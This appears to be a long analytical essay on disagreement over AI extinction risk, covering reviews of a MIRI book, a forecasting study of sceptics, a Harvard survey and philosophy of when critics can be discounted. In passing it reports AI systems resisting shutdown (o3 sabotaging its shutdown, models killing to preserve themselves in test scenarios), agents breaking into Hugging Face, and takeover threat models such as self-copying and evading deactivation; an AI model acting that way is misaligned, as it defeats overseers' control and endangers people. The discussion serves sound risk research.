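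S.K. offers stranger examples. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and Claude models drifted into what observers called "spiritual bliss". S.K. also points out that Grok started calling itself MechaHitler without anyone setting out to trick it. An xAI employee had apparently told it not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, an instruction that would not lead an ordinary person to do the same.

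The founders have the stronger argument about the word "alien", at least for the six behaviours listed, but this matters less than they suggest. A model that kills to preserve itself, even in a made-up scenario, is behaving as instrumental convergence predicts, and that argument applies to human and inhuman motives alike. Tristan's point about selfish people is also a reply to the comparison with enhanced humans. Someone can favour making many people cleverer without wanting any one person to be more powerful than everyone else combined.

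Neither side in this exchange had much new evidence in 2026. In the forum discussion that January and February, Laing cited the book's list, which he called weak but meaningful evidence, and the book's opponents cited the rarity of the behaviour. Experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face later that year. Ng cited the break-in as a problem that engineers would fix, and the founders describe progress up to GPT-5 in the same way. In their account, OpenAI released its models, saw what went wrong and patched it, and the models became much more controllable without anyone "solving" alignment. The break-in doesn't refute this account, since patches can come after an incident, but it shows that improvements in chatbot behaviour had not made every experimental agent safe.

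### What would change the authors' minds

When a forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* turned to his salary, Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his views. He had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. In 2001 he told his main funder, who had been paying him to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on alignment would not succeed in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public.

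He has therefore changed course when it could have cost him money. But he became more alarmed both times, and a critic can't learn from either change what would make him less alarmed. In the dispute over Barnett's 2023 post, Soares made a prediction about language models trained only on old text, but he described it as only a tangential test.

Bensinger comes closer to naming a standard. He wants the world to stop, and to go ahead only when scientists agree that superintelligence won't kill everyone. He also complains that current fixes do not address any root cause in a way that researchers understand. This suggests that an explanation of why an AI has its goals would reassure MIRI more than good behaviour, however long it lasted. Progress in understanding AI systems' inner workings could provide that explanation, so the standard could in principle be met. The founders could reasonably call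 it too strict, since engineers made many technologies safe before they fully understood them.

Bensinger similarly asks optimists who hope that AI will help solve alignment what result would convince them that this approach wasn't working, and whether that result would come early enough for governments to act. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu don't name such a result in their essay either. They say that people will observe problems and correct them, but not how many failed corrections would show that the method had stopped working.

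### Whether the reviewers missed the central argument

MIRI's staff have replied to some reviewers who take the risk seriously but reject the book's confidence, saying that they read the book but missed its point. Bensinger wrote that the philosopher Will MacAskill is one of a group whose old misconceptions about MIRI's arguments "blinded" them a little when they read the book. Harms felt that Collier had got neither the details nor the big picture right.

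Collier did make mistakes. She treated an intelligence explosion as essential to the book's argument and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend it. Harms replied that the argument doesn't need one. Yudkowsky and Soares made this point deliberately in the story of Sable, where the AI can't improve itself much until it has taken over. In the comments, Collier accepted that her wording about the explosion had been too extreme. Collier had also written that Yudkowsky and Soares think studying current systems can teach us nothing. Harms answered that they consider such work insufficient, not useless, and that they describe the researchers who study AI's inner workings as heroes.

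Her main objection still stands after these corrections. The book says that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and Collier thinks this is true only if there is a large gap between that system and the ones before it. If AI improves gradually, she argues, people will learn from systems that are dangerous but not yet unbeatable. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers may have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but they still have only one chance. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Testing the general's loyalty while his army is small won't show what he will do when it is large.

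Both comparisons show that slow progress doesn't guarantee safety, but they assume that there is a moment when the AI becomes able to win. Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that whether an AI can win depends not only on its intelligence but also on how people and other AIs respond. Biologists had told her that the engineered diseases in stories of AI takeover would take many slow experiments to develop. The Mechanize founders make a related point about Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They suggest that AI systems may spend a long time in that middle range.

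Collier names the step she rejects, gives a reason and responds to the standard reply. She misstated parts of the book but did not miss its central argument. She says she would have agreed if the book had claimed only an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die.

In MacAskill's case, it was the proponent who misread the critic. Bensinger thought MacAskill was calling on governments to "sit back and let it happen" and opposed monitoring the chips used to train AI. MacAskill rejected both descriptions in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10%, and he favours doing many things at once, including finding ways to slow the most dangerous phase of progress. He worried that the book would make people confuse AI safety with stopping AI. He had recently failed to persuade someone who saw the field that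 way and was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who is more worried than MacAskill, called Bensinger's summary "a ridiculous straw man". MacAskill had written in his review that the risk of an AI takeover was "enormously important", but Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of describing a risk of one in 10,000. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident and should have asked, but he still thought MacAskill had been cagey about his own views and had repeatedly misrepresented MIRI's. MacAskill was partly to blame for the confusion. He had quoted the book's demand that it become illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, and dismissed it as extremely unlikely and possibly harmful. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this read as a much broader rejection of regulation than MacAskill could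 have meant.

MacAskill did address a specific step in the argument, the claim that there is only one try. He argued that people don't have to align a superintelligence unaided, because they can align an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align the next one, and so on. Bensinger replied that an AI too weak to notice that its own preferences don't ultimately fit with human welfare is probably also too weak to do the research properly.

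Bensinger and MacAskill disagreed more about which claim was central. Bensinger argued that MacAskill's hopes depend on several things going right, that nobody should be more than 90% sure that all of them will, and that this leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance and that he had not been arguing against one. Shlegeris agreed with MacAskill. Yudkowsky and Soares chose to make near-certain extinction the central claim of their book, so reviewers were entitled to respond to it.

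Bensinger thought weaker claims matter more for deciding what to do, and he has a point. Governments would have good reason to act on a 10% chance of extinction, and he and MacAskill agree that the world should be able to slow AI down. This makes MacAskill's disagreement with the book less important in practice, but it doesn't show that he overlooked its argument.

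## Sceptics who studied the arguments for weeks and were not persuaded

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to spend eight weeks on each other's arguments about AI. Half of them thought an AI catastrophe this century was very unlikely, and half thought it was a serious possibility. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. If people doubt AI risk because they haven't engaged with the arguments, eight weeks of engagement should have reduced their doubt. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

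### How the study worked

The institute designed the study partly to answer complaints about a tournament it held in 2022. Experts and superforecasters had estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

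Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments. He also doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. Researchers can test this version of the claim that critics have not engaged with the arguments.

For the new study, the institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved the experts in this group, so proponents have little reason to object to the choice of people who argued their case.

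The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century*, on how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. The sceptics and the concerned participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

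### The result

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

Even the second change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics did not move in a common direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, and their average fell slightly while their median rose.

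However, the institute had picked sceptics whom the arguments had already failed to move. They had been through one persuasion tournament and finished with estimates below 1%. The study therefore doesn't show what share of critics would change their minds after 80 hours, but it does show that some capable people can study the arguments at length and still reject the conclusion.

Stalemates like this are also common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* looked at projects in which scholars with opposing theories worked together, and found that about 34% of participants reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that fitted neither category.

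The institute's definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than the one most proponents use. It covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. An AI that took permanent control but kept a billion prosperous people alive would not count. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises that spring could count a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe, and they estimated the risk at 1%.

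Still, the definition accounts for only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

### Whether each side understood the other

On the video calls, participants had to summarise each other's views. After the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone in a survey for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for that side.

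The lists matched well. The concerned participants said that instrumental convergence is likely, that nobody knows how to solve alignment, that progress is fast and that competition makes companies careless. The sceptics attributed the same points to them. The concerned participants, in turn, correctly reported the sceptics' views that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the arguments are mostly theoretical. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, wrote in the voice of an exasperated opponent, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to answer the argument from instrumental convergence.

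This test is weaker than Caplan's or the one used in the Long Now debates. The researchers judged the match themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. The researchers also compared groups, so they could miss a poor summary from one person if Blake's was good.

Some of the sceptics' comments would not have satisfied a proponent. One sceptic, Gus, described extinction as a risk from "sentience", although he allowed that one might call it independent agency instead. None of the core arguments requires an AI to be conscious. Another, Flint, asked why anyone would assume that an AI had "relentlessly hostile intent". This is close to Pinker's objection about the lust for domination and has the same answer. But Flint put the risk at 1.1%, about ten times the median sceptic's figure, so this misreading can't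 explain why the others were so much less worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" in their summary, and "strong" evidence in their conclusion, that poor engagement or understanding doesn't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" fits better. They also allow that deeper understanding may require more than being able to summarise an argument, and may take longer to reach. That is possible, but a proponent who says the sceptics lacked this deeper understanding needs some way to recognise it other than by whether someone agrees.

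### What divided them

Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So most sceptics accepted something close to the premise about AI's ability that Pinker disputes.

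The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that businesses would take time to adopt new systems. Some expected powerful AI to remain a tool, or thought society would decide not to deploy it widely.

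The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that at least one of them happens in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
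| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are not far apart. Several sceptics found their own estimates alarmingly high, and one said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. Proponents who want governments to act may therefore disagree with such sceptics less than the gap between their estimates suggests.

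The disagreement about timing rested on a disagreement about how to reason. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Blake said that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory". The sceptics preferred to start from how often similar things had happened. Because the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, they thought rapid extinction was very unlikely. The concerned participants thought that past rates were a poor guide to something as new as a machine more intelligent than people. When they did use history, they pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

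Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics were multiplying the probabilities of the events that extinction requires, while concerned participants did the same for survival. Soares had made this point to Carlsmith, who answered that someone has to show which outcome really depends on many conditions. That answer applies here too. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

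The two groups also trusted different people. The institute asked how their estimates would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their own estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic would not move. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters. If the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would go up to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence, and doubt that they were simply deferring.

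### The best crux they could find

The institute asked participants to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if that event happened.

The question most likely to bring the groups together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can do three things:

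- devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the resources they need
- avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't happen, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%.

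Those changes are small beside the gap, as one pair's answers make clear. Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a difference of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so they would be about 30.3 points apart. If not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and they would be about 19.2 points apart. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities. The expected difference is then

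0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.) For this pair, all of the expected agreement comes from the case in which nothing alarming turns up and Yael becomes less worried.

Arithmetic partly explains such a modest result. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who disagree this much will usually each expect the evidence to favour them, so the small expected change is poor evidence that either side is stubborn.

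In the researchers' summary, theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. This is roughly right for the METR question but less true of demonstrations in general. The researchers also asked about four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains showing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts, and the median member of each group said these would make no difference. Gus expected more papers of this kind and thought they would only mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. Ume, a concerned participant, thought the effect was easy to demonstrate.

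People also do not always know what would change their minds. The institute asked participants how their estimates would change if there were two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After thinking for about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said their estimate would rise to 37%. When the institute asked again and gave them about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. They may have come to share Carlsmith's view, which Soares did not hold, that such disasters would be warnings that made people act.

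### What has happened since

The forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* end in May 2023, so they don't show whether the participants have changed their minds since. The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and some events since the forecasts are relevant to parts of it. OpenAI's o3 tried to sabotage its own shutdown in Palisade Research's tests, and experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Neither event alone meets the question's terms, which require evaluators to find all three abilities together, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it.

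Another of the study's questions, whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, has come much closer to an answer. An OpenAI model has now solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. In 2023 the median sceptic thought such an event twice as likely as the median concerned participant did, at 20% compared with 10%. Neither group thought it mattered much to the risk. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried.

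Superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress more broadly. In the 2022 tournament they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd, who had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

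Some short-term AI progress was predictable, so superforecasters can't excuse all their errors by saying that nobody could have known. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey was 40% for a very hard mathematics test, and the actual score was 40.7%, though the median forecast for a test of computer security skills was 20 points too low.

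AI may also be catching up with the sceptics at forecasting. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 19% chance that by 2030 an AI would be more accurate than the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters, and the median concerned participant gave 33%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Good Judgment, whose business depends on human superforecasters, replies that other skilled forecasters are not equivalent to superforecasters, and that AI companies have not accepted its invitation to a direct contest.

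This should somewhat lower our confidence in the sceptics' 0.12%, because part of their case was that things take longer than people expect. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. If AI is arriving decades earlier than the sceptics expected, then by their own reasoning some of the danger they placed after 2100 belongs before it. As a rough illustration, moving all of the table's 12% for the next century into this one would raise their estimate of a serious bad outcome before 2100 from 7.6% to nearly 20%.

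Much of the sceptics' case doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, though. Faster progress in mathematics is little evidence of whether an AI would want to harm people, whether killing everyone is feasible, or how governments would respond to early disasters. Neither superforecasters nor AI safety researchers have a proven record on such questions. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and they leave open how far accurate predictions about AI up to 2030 would justify trusting the same person's forecast for 2100.

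### A survey at Harvard

Some people changed their minds in much less time at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. He and Soares surveyed people before and after the event, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 who attended.

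The average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so a small shift in the audience's answers could move the median by 20 points.

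The people who moved were mostly those who knew least about the subject beforehand:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing at all about the arguments.)

This gives the charge some support, since we would expect it if some people are unworried only because they haven't heard the case. Short readings had no clear effect on the AI researchers in Field's survey, but an hour with an advocate did here. The pattern also fits the institute's study, since hearing the arguments may change a newcomer's mind, but someone who already knows them has less to learn.

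An equally good but less flattering explanation is that newcomers may be easier to persuade of anything, because they don't know the replies. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's after about an hour on the subject. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. But only two experts changed their estimates, both downward, and if each was equally likely to move up or down, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

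The audience was also very different from the sceptics in the institute's study. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying, and they started at 50%, whereas the median sceptic started at 0.1%. The survey question was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, which excludes the government action that many sceptics expect. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of whether critics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

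Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. They surveyed people straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. A similar evening with a critic as the main speaker would help show how much of the effect came from these particular arguments. If newcomers moved just as far in the other direction, their response to Soares would be weak evidence that they had been unworried because they did not know the arguments.

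## When no objection could count as engagement

A proponent can still say that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study hadn't engaged, but only by using a stricter definition of the word. The proponent might say that the sceptics learned to repeat the argument without understanding it, or that anyone who really understood it would agree with it. If engagement requires agreement, every new critic counts as further evidence that critics don't engage.

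It is fair to ask critics to understand the argument, since people can recite an argument they haven't grasped. In some subjects, understanding does lead to agreement. Someone who claims to follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but thinks the primes may run out, hasn't followed it. The case for AI risk is different because several of its premises are claims about the world. A person can understand the claim that training rarely gives an AI the goals its developers intend and still think it false.

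Critics and their sympathisers can misuse the word "engagement" in the same way. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, calls special fears of AI "strictly nonsensical", like a fear of ghosts. He thinks people take poorly defined human traits such as general intelligence, imagine "super" versions of them, and mistake the result for a coherent idea. When someone shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader recommended the discussion of it on LessWrong. The reply was that the commenters there hadn't engaged, because they had merely asserted that Rao's core argument was invalid. The reader answered that engagement "does not require conceding that the other person is right".

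The reader was right about the word and also gave a reason for disagreeing with Rao. Evolution has no mind or human traits, yet it produces viruses that disrupt civilisation, and a powerful enough search for effective designs could be dangerous in a similar way. This contradicts a specific step in Rao's essay, the claim that the fear depends on projecting human traits onto machines.

The complaint about the LessWrong commenters had some basis. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the top comment in the discussion there of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, admitted that he had "kinda skimmed" the essay. He still questioned a step in it. Rao allows that an AI with a robot body, trained on experience of the physical world, might become a capable agent. Byrnes pointed out that people can build such robots, and asked whether Rao thinks that nobody will, that the machine wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that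 it wouldn't be able to. In a comment under his essay, Rao gives something close to an answer. He expects such an AI to be an ordinary engineering risk, comparable at most to sharks or the coronavirus, and denies that more computing power could put it as far above people as people are above viruses. The two men disagree about what computing power can do, and they could argue about that without first settling who had engaged.

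Another LessWrong commenter responded to Rao differently, proposing that people have "a limited amount of time to see the danger" before they start making up philosophical excuses. On this theory, thinking for a long time counts against a critic. Anyone who also believes that critics haven't thought for long enough can dismiss a critic for any amount of thinking.

### How much one rejection should count

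A calculation with invented numbers shows what a proponent loses by dismissing everyone who disagrees. Suppose that 80% of careful readers accept an argument if it is sound, and 30% accept it if it is unsound. Someone with no idea whether a particular argument is sound gives it a 50% chance, then learns that one careful reader has rejected it. Careful readers reject 20% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones, so the chance that this one is sound falls to

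(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%.

Now suppose a proponent decides that anyone who rejects the argument can't have read it carefully. The proponent's estimate then stays at 50% no matter how many readers reject the argument. The proponent should ignore acceptances too, because if every "engaged" reader accepts the argument by definition, their acceptance is no evidence that it is sound.

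Counting only the acceptances can be badly misleading. If the argument is unsound and ten careful readers judge it independently, we would expect from the figures that three will accept it and seven will reject it. Given that result, someone who counts all ten judgments will put the chance that the argument is sound at about 0.3%, while someone who counts only the three acceptances will put it at 95%.

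Some critics really haven't read the arguments, though, and a fair calculation can allow for that. Suppose there is independent reason to think a critic 60% likely not to have read the argument, and that non-readers reject it 90% of the time whether or not it is sound. The chance of a rejection is then

- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the argument is sound
- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82 if it is unsound

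The chance that the argument is sound falls from 50% to about 43% (0.62 / (0.62 + 0.82)). The proponent may therefore give this critic's rejection much less weight than a careful reader's, but should still give it some.

A proponent can easily make this discount too large by accident. Non-readers reject the argument more often than readers do, so a rejection is some evidence that the critic hadn't read it, and raises the chance of that from 60% to 75%. The 43% already includes this effect. But a proponent who replaces the 60% with 75% and recalculates will get 46%, and doing it again gives 48%. Each repetition counts the same rejection as fresh evidence against the critic, and moves the estimate back towards the original 50%.

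These calculations count a rejection as one more person's verdict on the argument, and they don't apply to the reasons a critic gives. Byrnes admitted that he skimmed Rao's essay, which is a fair reason to give his overall verdict less weight, but his question about robots still needed an answer.

### Reinforced dogmatism

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) recalls that in Vienna in 1919, his friends who admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler saw these thinkers' theories confirmed wherever they looked. They also had an explanation ready for everyone who disagreed. A Marxist could say that class interest stopped people from seeing the truth, and a Freudian could blame repressions that still needed treatment.

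Popper connects this habit with an old and optimistic belief that anyone who sees the truth plainly will recognise it. People who believe this have to explain why anyone makes errors, and they usually blame prejudice or some harmful influence. Proponents who find the case for AI risk obvious are in a similar position. They have to explain why intelligent people reject it, and one of the more polite explanations is that those people haven't engaged with it.

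Popper calls a doctrine with a built-in way of deflecting criticism a "reinforced dogmatism". His first example is Hegel's philosophy. Critics show that a theory is wrong by finding a contradiction, either within it or between it and the facts. Hegel held that contradictions are a normal part of how thought develops, so finding one in his system did no damage. Popper thought later Marxists used Hegel's method, the dialectic, for the same purpose, and usually denounced critics for "their failure to understand the dialectic" or for being traitors.

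Nothing in the case for AI risk similarly allows its proponents to contradict themselves, and its premises are open to ordinary objections. Any resemblance is in how some proponents treat objectors. Popper also saw some value in stubbornness. In a footnote to *Was ist Dialektik?*, a German translation of his essay on the dialectic, he says that people who gave up a theory too soon would never discover its strengths. Proponents can therefore reasonably keep their view after hearing a good objection they can't yet answer, as long as they admit they have heard one.

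Popper himself accused his critics of not engaging with his views. He had proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. Philosophers of the Vienna Circle took this as a test of whether a sentence means anything, and many criticised it on that basis. Readers can check that this was a straw man, because Popper had called the problem of meaning a pseudo-problem in a letter from 1933. But he went further and wrote, "I have yet to meet a criticism of my views." His own footnote to that sentence mentions a criticism of his views, the objection that nobody can conclusively falsify a law of nature either. He complained that those critics had ignored his published reply, which is a much narrower fault than not engaging with his views.

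The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, define an immunizing strategy as an argument that protects a belief system from criticism or evidence without being part of that system. The claim that critics haven't engaged can work like this, since none of the core premises depends on it. Boudry and Braeckman contrast such strategies with defence mechanisms, which belong to the belief system itself. The idea that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win is closer to a defence mechanism, because it is part of the case for risk and also explains away reassuring evidence.

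One strategy they describe is to switch between versions of a theory and then accuse critics of misrepresenting it. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this to a medieval castle with a stone tower, the motte, beside open land, the bailey. People would rather live on the land but retreat to the tower when attacked. A proponent might argue that extinction is nearly certain, retreat under criticism to the claim that a 10% risk deserves attention, and then return to near-certainty when the critic has gone. The comparison applies only when the same opponent makes both claims. A critic who hears the strong claim from MIRI and the weaker one from Carlsmith has met two opponents with different views. Even with a single opponent, a critic has to check older texts to tell whether the opponent is retreating or fairly correcting a misreading, as in Barnett's dispute with MIRI.

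An accusation of dogmatism can also become impossible to rebut. Groisman (2007), in *What is Dialectic?*, complains that if every defence of the dialectic counts as one more dogmatic response, nobody can criticise Popper's account of it. This is a little unfair to Popper, who wrote only that Marxists dismissed critics "as a rule", but it is a good warning to his readers. At least one Marxist, Cornforth (1968), wrote a serious, book-length reply to Popper, *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*. But Cornforth also asks whether a mind can really be open if it can't see that privilege under capitalism depends on exploitation, which would mean that only people who share his view of capitalism are open-minded.

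Anyone who accuses proponents of making a self-sealing charge therefore needs a test that proponents who aren't doing this could pass. A simple one is to ask them to name a critic who has engaged with the arguments and still rejects the conclusion. The LessWrong commenter who dismissed Pinker and Tyson could name Robin Hanson, and Carlsmith could point to the superforecasters who reviewed his report. A proponent who can't think of anyone may just not have read many critics, but one who says no such critic could exist has made the charge impossible to refute.

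The case for AI risk could be sound even if some of its defenders dismissed every objection as a failure to engage. Popper likewise believed that Freud and Adler had seen important things even though their theories could explain any behaviour.

### Grounds for discounting a critic

The calculation above assumed independent reason to think that the critic hadn't read the argument. Philosophers have long debated whether a ground for discounting someone's opinion must be independent in this way, mostly in the case of epistemic peers, people who are as well informed as oneself and as able to judge the question. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga argues that one should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. He doesn't count everybody as a peer, but in a passage that Benjamin Sherman quotes, he says that one's assessment of the other person must be prior to thinking through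 the disputed issue, though it can take account of the circumstances in which the disagreement arose.

David Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls a similar requirement Independence. When deciding how far someone's disagreement should change my mind, I shouldn't rely on the reasoning that produced my opinion. Otherwise I could always argue that my view is true, so anyone who denies it is mistaken and can be ignored. A beginner could dismiss every expert in a field this way.

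In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend should become much less confident in $43. It would be silly to say that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43.

In a harder case, the first friend has also worked out the share on paper and with a calculator, checking it several ways, and the other claims to have done the same. Most people feel that the first friend can now stick with $43. Christensen thinks this is consistent with Independence, though it looks like an exception. Two people who really checked that carefully would almost never disagree, so something strange has happened. One of them may be joking, drunk or checking without paying attention. Each can rule these out more confidently for themselves than for the other.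 This reasoning doesn't rely on the answer being $43, and the first friend could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill.

That suggests proponents can test a reason for discounting a critic by asking whether they could have stated it before learning which side the critic took. A critic's admission of skimming the argument passes. So does a summary that misstates the published argument, because a reader can compare the two texts without deciding whether the argument is sound. "She can't have understood it, or she would agree" fails. Proponents also can't be as confident in the core premises as they would be in a bill they had checked thoroughly. People often disagree about AI risk, and Christensen points out that they rarely disagree about beliefs that justify that much confidence.

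Elga leaves proponents one way to avoid the requirement. In an example that McGlynn (2007) quotes, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them. Ann can therefore think Beth unlikely to be right about abortion without relying on her own reasoning about it. Elga uses this to answer the worry that his view is spineless, meaning it would force people to give up their opinions on anything controversial, but McGlynn suspected that the problem would return.

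A proponent could use Ann's reasoning against Pinker, and how fair that is depends on which of his opinions the proponent counts as mistakes. Later language models proved some of his forecasts about scaling wrong, which is a legitimate reason to give less weight to his views on AI progress. But his doubts about superintelligence are part of the dispute, so counting them as errors would use the case for AI risk to disqualify someone who rejects it. A critic who thinks LessWrong's members are wrong about a dozen other subjects could dismiss them just as easily.

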